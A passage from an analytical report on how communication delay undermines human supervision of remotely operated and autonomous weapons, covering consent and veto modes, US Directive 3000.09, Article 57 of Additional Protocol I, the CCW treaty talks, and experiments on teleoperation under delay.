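This error grows with the square of the time, so the same acceleration causes an error of only 6 metres over the two seconds of round-trip delay alone. Prediction therefore works better for an operator who keeps tracking the truck than for a system that takes one position and acts on it much later.

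A predicted position also contains no new information about the scene. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) notes that adding predicted markings to delayed video can improve an operator's awareness but does not recover what the delay has hidden. Newer methods generate whole future video frames, which could be riskier for targeting than a simple marker because a convincing picture of an empty road would not show a child who had just run onto it.

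### A target box on the wrong vehicle

Software can draw a box in the wrong place even when it has calculated every position correctly. A box's coordinates are only a few numbers, so they can arrive sooner than the video. If the coordinates for a moving truck arrive 0.8 seconds before their video frame, and the screen draws the newest box on the newest frame, the box appears where the truck will be 0.8 seconds later. If the truck is moving at 15 metres per second, the box is 12 metres ahead of it.

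In a line of traffic, a 12-metre offset can put the box on another vehicle. If the software has correctly selected a rocket launcher but the box appears on the bus in front, the operator may veto a lawful attack. It is worse if the software wrongly selects the bus and the launcher is driving just ahead of it, because the box then appears around the launcher and the operator sees no reason to veto the attack.

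Military video standards allow for this sort of separation. According to Geospatial Intelligence Forum's *Standards for Motion*, one common way of sending video over a network carries the images and the data about them as separate streams, so the standards require time stamps and synchronisation. A test form from JITC (2023), the US military's interoperability test command, has boxes for both synchronous and asynchronous data. According to the documentation for ImpleoTV's commercial software, *MISB 0903 Converter Library Version 2.0.7*, target data can travel independently of any video.

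The format listed in ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* has fields for a precise time stamp and a video frame number alongside the box and its confidence level, so a display can hold each box until the matching frame arrives. The box then lines up with the truck in the video, although both show positions from 1.2 seconds earlier.

Matching time stamps do not prove that the box is in the right place. Surgeons have a similar problem when software draws an instrument's tracked position over live video. *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* (2026) measures the time difference between each video frame and the tracking data drawn on it, and notes that software can reduce this measured difference to zero by interpolating between measurements. If the targeting camera's clock is wrong by 0.8 seconds, the time stamps match perfectly but the box is 12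 metres off. Testers can find such an error only by filming a moving object whose true position they know, because the box would look correct on a parked truck filmed by a steady camera.

### Late commands in consent mode and veto mode

Even with the same deadline and reaction times, a late command does different harm in consent mode than in veto mode. In consent mode, the system doesn't fire if the operator's approval misses the deadline, and a lawful target may escape. If a stop command is late in veto mode, the system fires at something the operator had decided to spare.

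| | Consent mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a late command | missed engagement | unwanted engagement |
| Commands too late with H = 7 s | 13% of approvals | 13% of vetoes |
| Commands too late with H = 5 s | 33% of approvals | 33% of vetoes |
| Link lost throughout the window | nothing is engaged | everything selected is engaged |

Whether delay does more harm in consent mode or veto mode depends on how often the software is wrong and how bad each kind of failure is. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong and f the share of commands that arrive too late, and assume the operator always decides correctly. Per proposal, delay then causes f × (1 − p) missed engagements in consent mode and f × p unwanted ones in veto mode. The software in the previous section was wrong in about 68% of its proposals, so with it, veto mode does less harm only if missing a lawful target is more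 than twice as bad as attacking a wrong one. Because the wrong target may be a bus, that position is very hard to defend.

The choice between consent and veto changes if only one proposal in a hundred is wrong and a missed missile could sink a ship. The size of the delay, f, cancels out of this comparison, so under these assumptions a slower link makes both modes worse but is not a reason to switch from consent to veto.

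Consent mode has its own danger, because a delayed approval may reach the weapon after the scene has changed and still trigger an attack. Making approvals expire after a few seconds can prevent this, but an expiry time does not help when a veto arrives too late.

Armed forces tend to choose veto mode when events move quickly. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* reports that NATO air-power thinkers expect people to move from approving attacks to holding a veto as the pace increases. A faster pace usually also shortens the veto window, so forces are likely to rely on vetoes just when vetoes are most likely to arrive too late. A remote operator may have more control over a fast engagement by setting limits beforehand than by holding a veto. On warships with the Aegis air defence system, the commander chooses among preset programmes for different threats and does not approve every shot.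 Link delay hardly matters to a decision made an hour earlier, though the programme may not fit what then happens.

### Letting the machine calculate how long it can wait

A machine can give its operator more usable decision time by waiting longer before it acts, but how long it can safely wait depends on the situation. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, worked out the safe wait for a drone on a possible collision course with another aircraft. The drone can avoid the collision by itself, but its remote pilot may prefer a different manoeuvre, and the pilot's command arrives after a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds.

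They modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choices whose results are partly random. Its states combine the other aircraft's relative position and altitude with its speed, heading and relative vertical speed. At each one-second step the drone either waits or takes evasive action, while the other aircraft may turn, climb or change speed at random. Evading scores zero. Waiting scores

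1 − min(1220/horizontal miss distance, 122/vertical separation)

with distances in metres. The horizontal miss distance is how far apart the aircraft would be, horizontally, at their closest point. Waiting scores above zero as long as at least one of the two distances is large enough. If both fall below their limits, it scores below zero and evading becomes the better choice for that step. The solution also takes into account what may happen later.

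A map derived from the model shows how long the drone can wait in each state. The times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds, mostly between 5 and 10, and were shorter when the aircraft approached head-on. The drone waits for its pilot if the map shows it has at least four seconds and no dangerous approach is expected. Otherwise the onboard system takes over.

When a late command arrives, the drone checks whether the command is still safe and carries it out if it is. Otherwise, the drone looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, then one in the same plane (horizontal or vertical), and then any safe manoeuvre. For example, a late order to turn left might become a sharper left turn.

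Tabassum and Bai tested this in 10,000 simulated four-minute encounters. When the delay varied, the onboard system took over because no command had arrived 10,278 times, down from 87,153. The drone received 16% more pilot commands, and no run ended in a near mid-air collision. When the drone replaced an unsafe command, it matched the pilot's direction 84% of the time on average.

Much of the fall in takeovers follows from the study's design, because the comparison system handed over control as soon as a command was missing. A statistical model simulated the pilot and chose manoeuvres with standard avoidance software, so no human had to make decisions under pressure. When the delay was always five seconds, a fixed five-second wait did about as well as the map. The researchers did not test a fixed wait with varying delays, where the map should have helped most.

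The safety results are also less clear than the summary suggests. With varying delay, the drone that waited came too close to the other aircraft in fewer encounters than the drone that did not wait, but its calculated probability of being too close was about 19% higher. Both could be true if its close approaches lasted longer. All the close approaches were mild by the paper's measure. The paper rates the risk as "remote" by dividing the probability by the total simulated flight hours. This makes little sense, because simulating twice as many encounters would halve the reported risk.

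The four-second threshold is another weak point. The varying delays had a mean of about 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 3, so roughly 63% of commands would take longer than four seconds. Covering 95% of them would require a threshold of about ten seconds, and in most states the map did not allow the drone to wait that long.

Two parts of the scheme also apply to targeting. A weapon system could calculate how long it can wait for its operator instead of using a fixed limit, and it could check every late command against the current scene before acting on it. The fallback is harder to apply. A drone that receives no command from its pilot can turn away, usually with little harm. The equivalent for most weapons is to hold fire. Firing without a command could be justified only for a system defending against something like an incoming missile.

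Replacing a late command with a similar one can be reasonable when steering a drone, but it would be dangerous in targeting. A drone that receives a late order to turn left can turn more sharply to compensate. But if a weapon receives a late approval for a truck it can no longer find, it must not search for the most similar truck, and it should always stop when commanded to.

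## What law and military policy require

The law of war obliges attackers to call off some attacks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions they must take to spare civilians. Under paragraph 2(b), they must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has its own detailed policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

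### Cancelling an attack on the strength of an old picture

The duty in paragraph 2(b) begins when the problem becomes apparent, and the treaty sets no time limit for noticing it. In the ten-second example above, the operator had to press stop within 8.2 seconds of the drone selecting the truck. If a bus turns onto the road after eight seconds, it appears on the screen at 9.2 seconds, one second too late. The operator can no longer protect the people on the bus, but has probably not broken the rule, because the problem was not apparent while a command could still work.

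The legal question then shifts to those who planned the attack. Article 57 also requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. They know how slow the link is, or could measure it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applies similar reasoning to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, including systems in veto mode. The user of such a weapon can't know exactly what it will strike or when, so the ICRC holds that commanders must judge every possible strike in advance, accounting for any relevant change they can reasonably foresee between activation and the strike.

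The period in which nobody can respond to a change at the scene may be much longer than the link delay. In the example, picture age, command delay and the machine's response time add up to 3 seconds. If the operator needs another 4 seconds to react, any change in the last 7 seconds of the 10-second window comes too late for a veto. If the missile then flies for 20 seconds and can't be diverted, the period grows to 27 seconds, in which a bus at 54 km/h travels about 400 metres.

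On the Red Cross's reading, the commander has to protect civilians during those 27 seconds in some other way, such as by activating the system only where no civilian vehicle can come within 400 metres of a target. Replacing the satellite with a direct radio link would shorten the period by less than two seconds. A missile that accepts an abort command in flight would help far more.

Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to make these judgements. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but not human judgement, and that weapons may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. On that view, onboard software could fulfil the duty to cancel by checking the road continuously until the last moment, and link delay would hardly matter. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and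 cannot delegate this to a machine.

Jensen is right that states have never agreed on a requirement for human judgement, but he is predicting that capable software will exist. The dispute over this requirement matters less for software that can only call attacks off. Such software does not replace a person's judgement that the attack is lawful, so it seems compatible with both views. It also works without a communications link.

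### How the US directive classifies weapons

Directive 3000.09 determines which weapons with autonomous functions need approval from senior Pentagon officials, and sets rules to keep people in control of them. The original is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Its replacement has the same title, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and defines three categories:

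- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track and identify potential targets, rank them, choose the moment to fire and guide the weapon.
- An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design allows operators to step in and end an engagement.

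A drone that looks for trucks carrying rocket launchers is semi-autonomous if its operator selects one truck or one particular convoy. It is autonomous if it may attack any rocket launcher it finds, because a type of target does not count as a specific target group. A drone that picks a truck and fires ten seconds later unless the operator objects is also autonomous, and the operator's stop button makes it operator-supervised at most. Consent mode therefore roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, and veto mode the operator-supervised one.

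The definition fits less well on timing. The operator of a semi-autonomous system selects the target, but the software may determine when to fire. The definition doesn't limit the time between selection and firing, so a minute-old approval still counts as the operator's selection.

The category also determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. New autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones and attack only objects, such as incoming missiles, and not people.

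Whether a defensive weapon should count as "operator-supervised" depends partly on its communication link. An operator who can stop a gun in time when sitting next to it may not be able to do so over a slow satellite connection. The directive contains no test of delay to distinguish the two cases.

### Stopping "before unacceptable levels of damage occur"

Under the Department of Defense's definition, operators of a supervised system must be able to terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets a limit on damage rather than time. A gun that shoots at the wrong aircraft could still meet the definition if its operator stops it before the second shot and the possible damage from the first is considered acceptable. The directive does not define "unacceptable" separately, but its definition of an unintended engagement ties unacceptable collateral damage to the law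 of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The commander's instructions therefore seem to help set the threshold.

A drone with one missile does all its damage with the first shot, so a veto has to take effect before release, or in flight if the missile can still turn away. With seven seconds of usable decision time, 13% of the correct vetoes in the example came too late. The directive has no criterion a tester could use to decide whether that rate would pass.

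The definition also covers cases in which the weapon system fails, and the directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these passages could mean that operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon even when the link is failing. A remote stop button doesn't work once its link is dead, so the force would need a second link, a person near the weapon, or a system that stops by itself when it loses contact.

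This reading may go further than the drafters intended, because the definition describes what a system is "designed to provide", not what it must achieve every time. It still gives a reviewer good reason to ask what a supposedly supervised weapon does when nobody can communicate with it.

### What the operator must see, and when the system must ask

The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and give operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

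Only the first of these rules helps much with delay. An operator who knows which actions the system will perform also knows what happens if they do nothing. The rule on feedback is weaker because it does not cover the age of the information. A screen that reads "holding fire" may show what the drone was doing 1.2 seconds ago. The directive also does not explicitly require the display to distinguish a stop command the operator has sent from one the weapon has received. The misleading countdown in the example might pass a review, although a strict reviewer could object that out-of-date feedback is not transparent.

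The Department of Defense also requires a system to complete an engagement within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must either terminate the engagement or "obtain" further input from the operator before it continues. The 2012 version of this rule mentioned only the timeframe and allowed the system to "seek" input.

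The difference between "seek" and "obtain" matters when the communication link is poor. A drone that requests input and receives no reply has sought input but has not obtained it, so under the newer wording it is not permitted to continue. A system in veto mode therefore effectively has to switch to consent mode once it is outside its limits.

A slow link breaches those limits only if someone includes delay among them. A commander could order that the drone may attack only while the round-trip delay stays below two seconds, and the drone would then have to stop or request operator input whenever the delay rose above that. The directive allows such a constraint but does not require it.

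### The missing sentence about lost communications

The 2012 version explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the system would not select and engage new targets on its own. It could attack only what an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence and contains no explanation for the change.

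| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost link | no new targets for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | no specific rule |
| Engagement outside its limits | terminate it or seek operator input | terminate it or obtain operator input |
| Limits that count | timeframe | timeframe, area and other constraints |
| Feedback on system status | "traceable" | "transparent" |
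| Purpose of testing and training | to "ensure" that systems work as intended | to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | those protecting crewed bases and platforms | also those protecting drones, and networked defences located away from the base |

The omission has less practical effect than it might seem to. The 2023 version exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone intended to choose its own targets after losing contact would therefore normally need senior approval. Even under the old rule, senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside it.

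But the old sentence also covered unintended behaviour and links that were merely degraded. A tester could cite it to demand a trial with a jammed link. Today a tester would have to rely on more general wording about realistic enemy countermeasures and the consequences of failure.

Even under the old rule, if an operator had approved a truck as a target and the link then failed, the drone could still attack the truck after a bus had pulled up beside it. The rule did not apply to autonomous weapons or specify how much delay made communications "degraded".

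The wider exemption for supervised defences may matter as much as the missing sentence. In 2012 it covered static defence of crewed installations and onboard defence of crewed platforms, where an operator could often be close to the weapon. The newer version explicitly includes networked systems located elsewhere, so the path between operator, sensor and weapon may be longer and slower.

### The revision ordered in 2026

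On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the memorandum aims to speed up the use of AI in national security while ensuring that systems are reliable, steerable and controllable.

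Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry in a letter to the defence secretary dated a week after the memorandum (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He doubted that the government had properly analysed how changes to the directive might endanger American troops and allies. He asked six questions, none of them about communication delay or lost links. They included how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and stop adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause it. One question also covered targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which the directive does not regulate when the software is separate from a weapon system.

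In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours an update and considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. For remote operators, a more useful update would state when an operator is too far behind events to count as supervising.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not release. Humans currently initiate actions, while the new doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

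A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, while the doctrine describes a possible future, so the two are consistent. But if "monitoring" comes to mean that an attack proceeds unless a human vetoes it, late commands will lead to unwanted attacks instead of missed targets.

### What counts as timely

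The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) called human supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements", and asked for designs that allow "meaningful, timely, human intervention". ICRC (2022) again asked for effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. The ICRC's 2026 position paper repeats these requests and adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary.

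According to that paper, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Its examples include close-in weapon systems, which are short-range defences against incoming missiles, and active protection systems, which shield vehicles. These examples are weak evidence that supervision works over a satellite link, because the crew is often in the same ship or vehicle as the weapon.

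None of these documents gives a figure for "timely". A sensible interpretation is that an intervention is timely if it takes effect before the harm it is meant to prevent, so any figure would depend on the weapon, the communication link and the operator.

The Red Cross's proposed limits on targets may do more to prevent errors caused by delay than its call for timely intervention. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An outdated image can make the bus look like a lawful target after it has stopped being one, whereas a tank's status rarely changes in two seconds. The restriction does not protect a civilian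 car that drives up beside the tank, so the operator still needs a recent image of the surroundings.

The paper also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. An outdated image is most dangerous when the target is a person, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment.

In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, the British government took a different approach, arguing that human control comes from the cumulative effect of many safeguards over a weapon's whole life. It thought that focusing only on critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets, would probably not be enough. It also saw no clear evidence that existing law was inadequate.

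This makes sense for a slow link, because other safeguards have to do more when a veto may arrive too late. But a government could misuse the idea by counting a veto that rarely works as one safeguard among many.

### The treaty talks

Governments have held their main discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapons. A group of governmental experts drew up possible elements of a new agreement. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional, and no part of it was to count as agreed until every part was.

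Under that draft, states should ensure that lethal autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain a mechanism that automatically destroys, deactivates or neutralises them. Because of the "and/or", a state could comply by building a weapon that shuts down after ten minutes and that no operator can stop sooner. Such a timer is valuable on an unreliable link because it works without a signal, but it is not an override, because the operator could not use it to stop the weapon if a bus arrived in the third minute.

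The draft also called for limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. Under the draft, states should provide understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. But the draft covered only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. It therefore does not cover a system that waits for the operator to approve each target, even if the operator approves every one.

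The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. Some of them read the text narrowly. Türkiye, for example, joined on the understanding that the references to control set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript.

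Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, adds that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop" instead. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, although most countries supported one.

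The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. New treaty rules on intervention are unlikely before late 2028, whatever the experts produce.

### Where the texts could be measured

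| Text | Wording on time or stopping | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(b) | cancel or suspend once a problem "becomes apparent" | binding on parties to the protocol |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | terminate "before unacceptable levels of damage occur"; finish within the intended timeframe | US policy, revision ordered |
| Red Cross position (2026) | "timely intervention and deactivation" | recommendation |
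| CCW experts' draft (December 2025) | deactivation "in a timely manner", or a self-acting mechanism | provisional, not binding |

None of these texts sets a maximum for picture age, command delay or jitter, or a minimum share of overrides that must succeed. The American rule on timeframes comes closest to a measurable limit, because a commander can set a number and testers can check whether the system stays within it. But that number would limit the length of the engagement, not the delay on the link. ARI gives a specific figure, a five-second minimum, but only as a proposal.

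The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Testers could therefore slow or jam the link and count how many stop commands still take effect in time. They would have to choose the pass mark themselves, unless a technical standard for control stations supplied one.

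## Experiments on delay and on displays that compensate for it

Researchers have delayed people's controls in experiments since at least 1949. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, describe a US Air Force study from that year in which any delay, even one under a third of a second, made people track less accurately. In later experiments people stacked blocks, drove robots, fought simulated dogfights and threaded wires through model arteries. None of them had to veto an attack, so the results apply more closely to steering a camera or a laser spot than to pressing a stop button.

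### Moving, stopping and waiting

When a remote arm responds with a delay of a second or more, operators give up trying to control it smoothly and instead make a short movement, stop, and wait to see the result before making the next one. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) asked people to grasp a small block using a simple manipulator with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. They found that they could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) reported that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously.

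In simplified form, the prediction is

T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N the number of stops, d the round-trip delay and r the reaction time after each stop. A ten-second task with four stops, a two-second delay and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds would take 18.8 seconds.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, confirmed the pattern with three people and a more capable arm that copied the operator's hand movements. He ran one videotape through two recorders to delay the picture by 3.5 seconds. The delay hurt performance most on the parts of a task that needed the most precision, such as lowering a plate over a peg. Delay may likewise interfere more with putting a crosshair exactly on a truck than with finding the road the truck is on.

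In the NASA study *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (Pennington, 1983), four young people guided a simulated probe into a series of holes. They switched to a move-and-wait strategy at a delay of a quarter of a second, the shortest Pennington tried. With the better of two control methods, the task took an average of about 137 seconds plus 145 seconds for each second of delay, so a two-second delay roughly tripled the time, to 427 seconds. Delay did not reduce accuracy, but Pennington had told participants that accuracy mattered more than speed, and the holes did not move.

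An operator with a deadline cannot trade time for accuracy in this way. In the earlier example, an operator with seven seconds of usable decision time and a two-second round trip can correct the camera's aim three times and has one second left to think.

### Steering by hand

The driver of a moving vehicle can't pause to wait out a delay without stopping the vehicle. In experiments by Adams in the early 1960s, which Leslie and colleagues summarise, people steered a small robot vehicle at less than two miles an hour. They were on target 98% of the time with no delay, 85% with a delay of half a second, 55% with one second and 25% with two.

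Leslie had also asked 31 people to keep a light in step with another light that jumped from side to side. Without delay, they could follow changes of up to about 0.8 cycles per second. For a delay T of more than one second, the limit was roughly

f = 0.14 / T^0.7

which for two seconds gives 0.086 cycles per second, or one full swing every 12 seconds. If the same limit holds for a camera, an operator with a two-second round trip could not keep a crosshair on a truck that weaves faster than that.

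Much shorter delays also measurably impair performance. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten volunteers drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. The delay between joystick and robot ranged from zero to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, participants slowed down and strayed further from the route. Between adjacent steps, the first statistically significant loss of both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. By the paper's measure of effect size, eta squared, delay accounted for 67% of the variation in speed and 81% of the variation in path error. Both are very large effects, though estimates from ten people are rough.

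The loss may well begin at a shorter delay, and 200 to 300 milliseconds may only be the point at which it became large enough to detect with ten participants. Participants had practised without delay, so unfamiliarity may also explain part of the loss. The researchers also recorded brain activity. Signals linked to mental workload first changed between 100 and 200 milliseconds and levelled off at about 400, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a maximum allowable delay. That is an odd choice, because driving had already worsened at 300 milliseconds. The signals may have levelled off only because participants could not put in any more effort.

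Thirtyacre's experiment had the participants most like real military operators, 29 experienced American fighter pilots. Each fought 12 simulated one-on-one dogfights against a computer-controlled opponent, at six round-trip delays from zero to 1.25 seconds, without knowing which delay applied. The score measured position, from 1 for a pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it to −1 for a pilot directly in front of it.

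A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and pilots often did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds, scores fell by 0.406 in fights that started at high speed and by 0.470 in fights that started at low speed. In the high-speed fights, the score fell by 0.197 over the first second of delay and by another 0.209 between 1 and 1.25 seconds. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

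Real satellite links have round trips of about 0.5 to 2 seconds, which is in the harmful part of this range or beyond it. Thirtyacre's pilots had a better aircraft than their opponent, which helped them recover from mistakes, so the fall in the score is a better guide to the effect of delay than the score itself.

He also noticed that longer delays kept pilots busy correcting their own aircraft, so they only occasionally went back to observing. An operator struggling to keep a delayed camera on a truck may similarly fail to notice a bus pulling up beside it.

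Thirtyacre, Chen and colleagues, and Leslie and colleagues all put the entire delay between the controls and the vehicle and showed the scene without delay. This makes little difference for steering, because the correction arrives equally late either way. But their participants never had to remember that the picture was old, which an operator with an uncorrected countdown forgets.

Software that doesn't adapt to delay can fail abruptly. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes 180 simulated runs in which an automatic controller kept a vehicle in its lane using delayed video. The controller worked reliably until the video was about 150 milliseconds old, but by 225 milliseconds the share of completed runs had fallen sharply. The human drivers got worse more gradually, probably in part because they slowed down.

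### Constant and varying delay

People can learn to allow for a steady delay, so a varying delay should be worse. Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation*, cite an experiment in which a short variable delay could do more harm than a longer constant one. They also cite a comparison of ways to show video to a remote driver over a mobile network, in which holding early frames back to even out the delay worked better than showing each frame as soon as it arrived.

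More recent results are mixed. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, had eight clinicians and eight engineering students guide a wire through a model of the arteries that lead to the head. They made 480 attempts under 15 network conditions. In three of these, the delay stayed at about 200 milliseconds each way but the jitter rose from almost nothing to 20, 50 or 80 milliseconds. Attempts took longest at 20 milliseconds of jitter, but at 80 milliseconds they were quicker than with a nearly constant delay. Failures rose from two in 32 attempts to four, which could easily be chance.

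*Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025) reports that a constant delay caused larger errors and longer times than a randomly varying one when operators controlled a heavy machine remotely. This comparison shows the effect of jitter only if both delays have the same average.

It therefore remains unclear how much jitter alone harms an operator's skill. The jitter in the artery experiment was also mild compared with the spikes on the mobile network in Montana.

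The artery experiment included a condition meant to resemble a geostationary satellite link, with 250 milliseconds of delay each way, some jitter, lost data and less bandwidth. The success rate fell from 93.8% to 78.1%, and the average attempt time rose from 63.5 to 94.3 seconds. Because all four factors changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from the delay.

Prakash and colleagues dealt with jitter by having their car hold each command until its delay reached a value that 95% of recent commands had stayed below. If most commands arrived after 30 milliseconds and 95% within 60, the car would act on each of those commands 60 milliseconds after it was sent. A predictable response is worth the extra wait for steering, but a stop command gains nothing from waiting and should take effect when it arrives.

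### Predicting the operator's own vehicle

People who steer through a delay have to remember every command that has not yet taken effect and work out where it will leave the vehicle. A predictive display does this for them. Leslie and colleagues tested one on 30 Stanford students with a delay of 2.6 seconds, about the time a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. A marker on the television picture showed the combined effect of all the steering commands from the last 2.6 seconds. Each student drove 48 short runs at 2 to 5 miles an hour, on simulated ground that was flat, pitched, rolled, or both pitched and rolled.

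The marker reduced the variance of the steering error in every condition, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.0. The square roots of the variances give typical errors, which are easier to interpret. At 5 miles an hour, the typical errors compare with those for driving without delay as follows.

| Ground | Delay, no marker | Delay with marker | Error removed by marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 11.2 times as large | 6.7 times | 40% |
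| Pitching | 13.7 times | 10.0 times | 27% |
| Rolling | 7.7 times | 5.7 times | 27% |
| Rolling and pitching | 8.3 times | 6.5 times | 22% |

Even with the marker, students steered far worse with a delay than without one. Braisted, who designed this type of predictor, had concluded from earlier tests on a football field that it let people drive nearly as well with a delay as without one, but the larger experiment does not support that. Leslie and colleagues thought the predictor might be "somewhat misleading" because it ignored the vehicle's pitching and rolling. It did help less on moving ground at 5 miles an hour, though the pattern was less regular at lower speeds.

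Later papers are also broadly positive. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) cites a 20% gain in efficiency from a predictive display. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) describes such displays as effective but notes that the prediction becomes less accurate in conditions the vehicle model leaves out, such as a slippery road or a crosswind. The display can then stop matching the vehicle's actual movement.

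Prakash and colleagues redraw the whole picture instead of adding a marker, and they tested this with a real car on a mobile network. If the car is moving at 4 metres per second and the round trip takes 0.4 seconds, the driver sees the road as it should look from 1.6 metres further on. The software predicts only the car's motion, so a pedestrian who has since stepped off the kerb still appears to be standing on it.

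The same paper describes a display that draws the path along which the remote car will brake if the connection fails. The driver has to keep that path clear at all times. The calculation leaves out the command delay, so the real path may differ slightly from the drawn one.

### Predicting somebody else's vehicle

All these displays predict the motion of a vehicle that the operator is steering. The software has a record of the commands in transit, so only disturbances and errors in its model can make the prediction wrong. A targeting display has to predict the motion of a vehicle that someone else is driving, without information about what that driver will do next. The experiments therefore give good reason to predict where a drone's camera will point, but much less reason to trust a predicted position for a truck. Thirtyacre's recommendation of a predictive display, which he did not test,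 also concerns the pilot's own aircraft.

Suppose the truck turns off at a junction. Until the picture of the turn arrives, the software keeps moving the target box straight ahead, perhaps onto another truck, and nothing shows that the box's position is a guess. An operator who would have hesitated over an old picture may now approve the attack, or see no reason to veto it. The box jumps back once the software receives a newer position, but by then it may be too late to stop the attack.

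### Telling the operator about the delay

A simpler approach would be to tell operators how long the delay is and let them allow for it, but there is little evidence on whether this helps. Prakash and colleagues showed their driver the current network delay, but they compared driving with and without the redrawn picture, so they did not measure the effect of displaying the delay.

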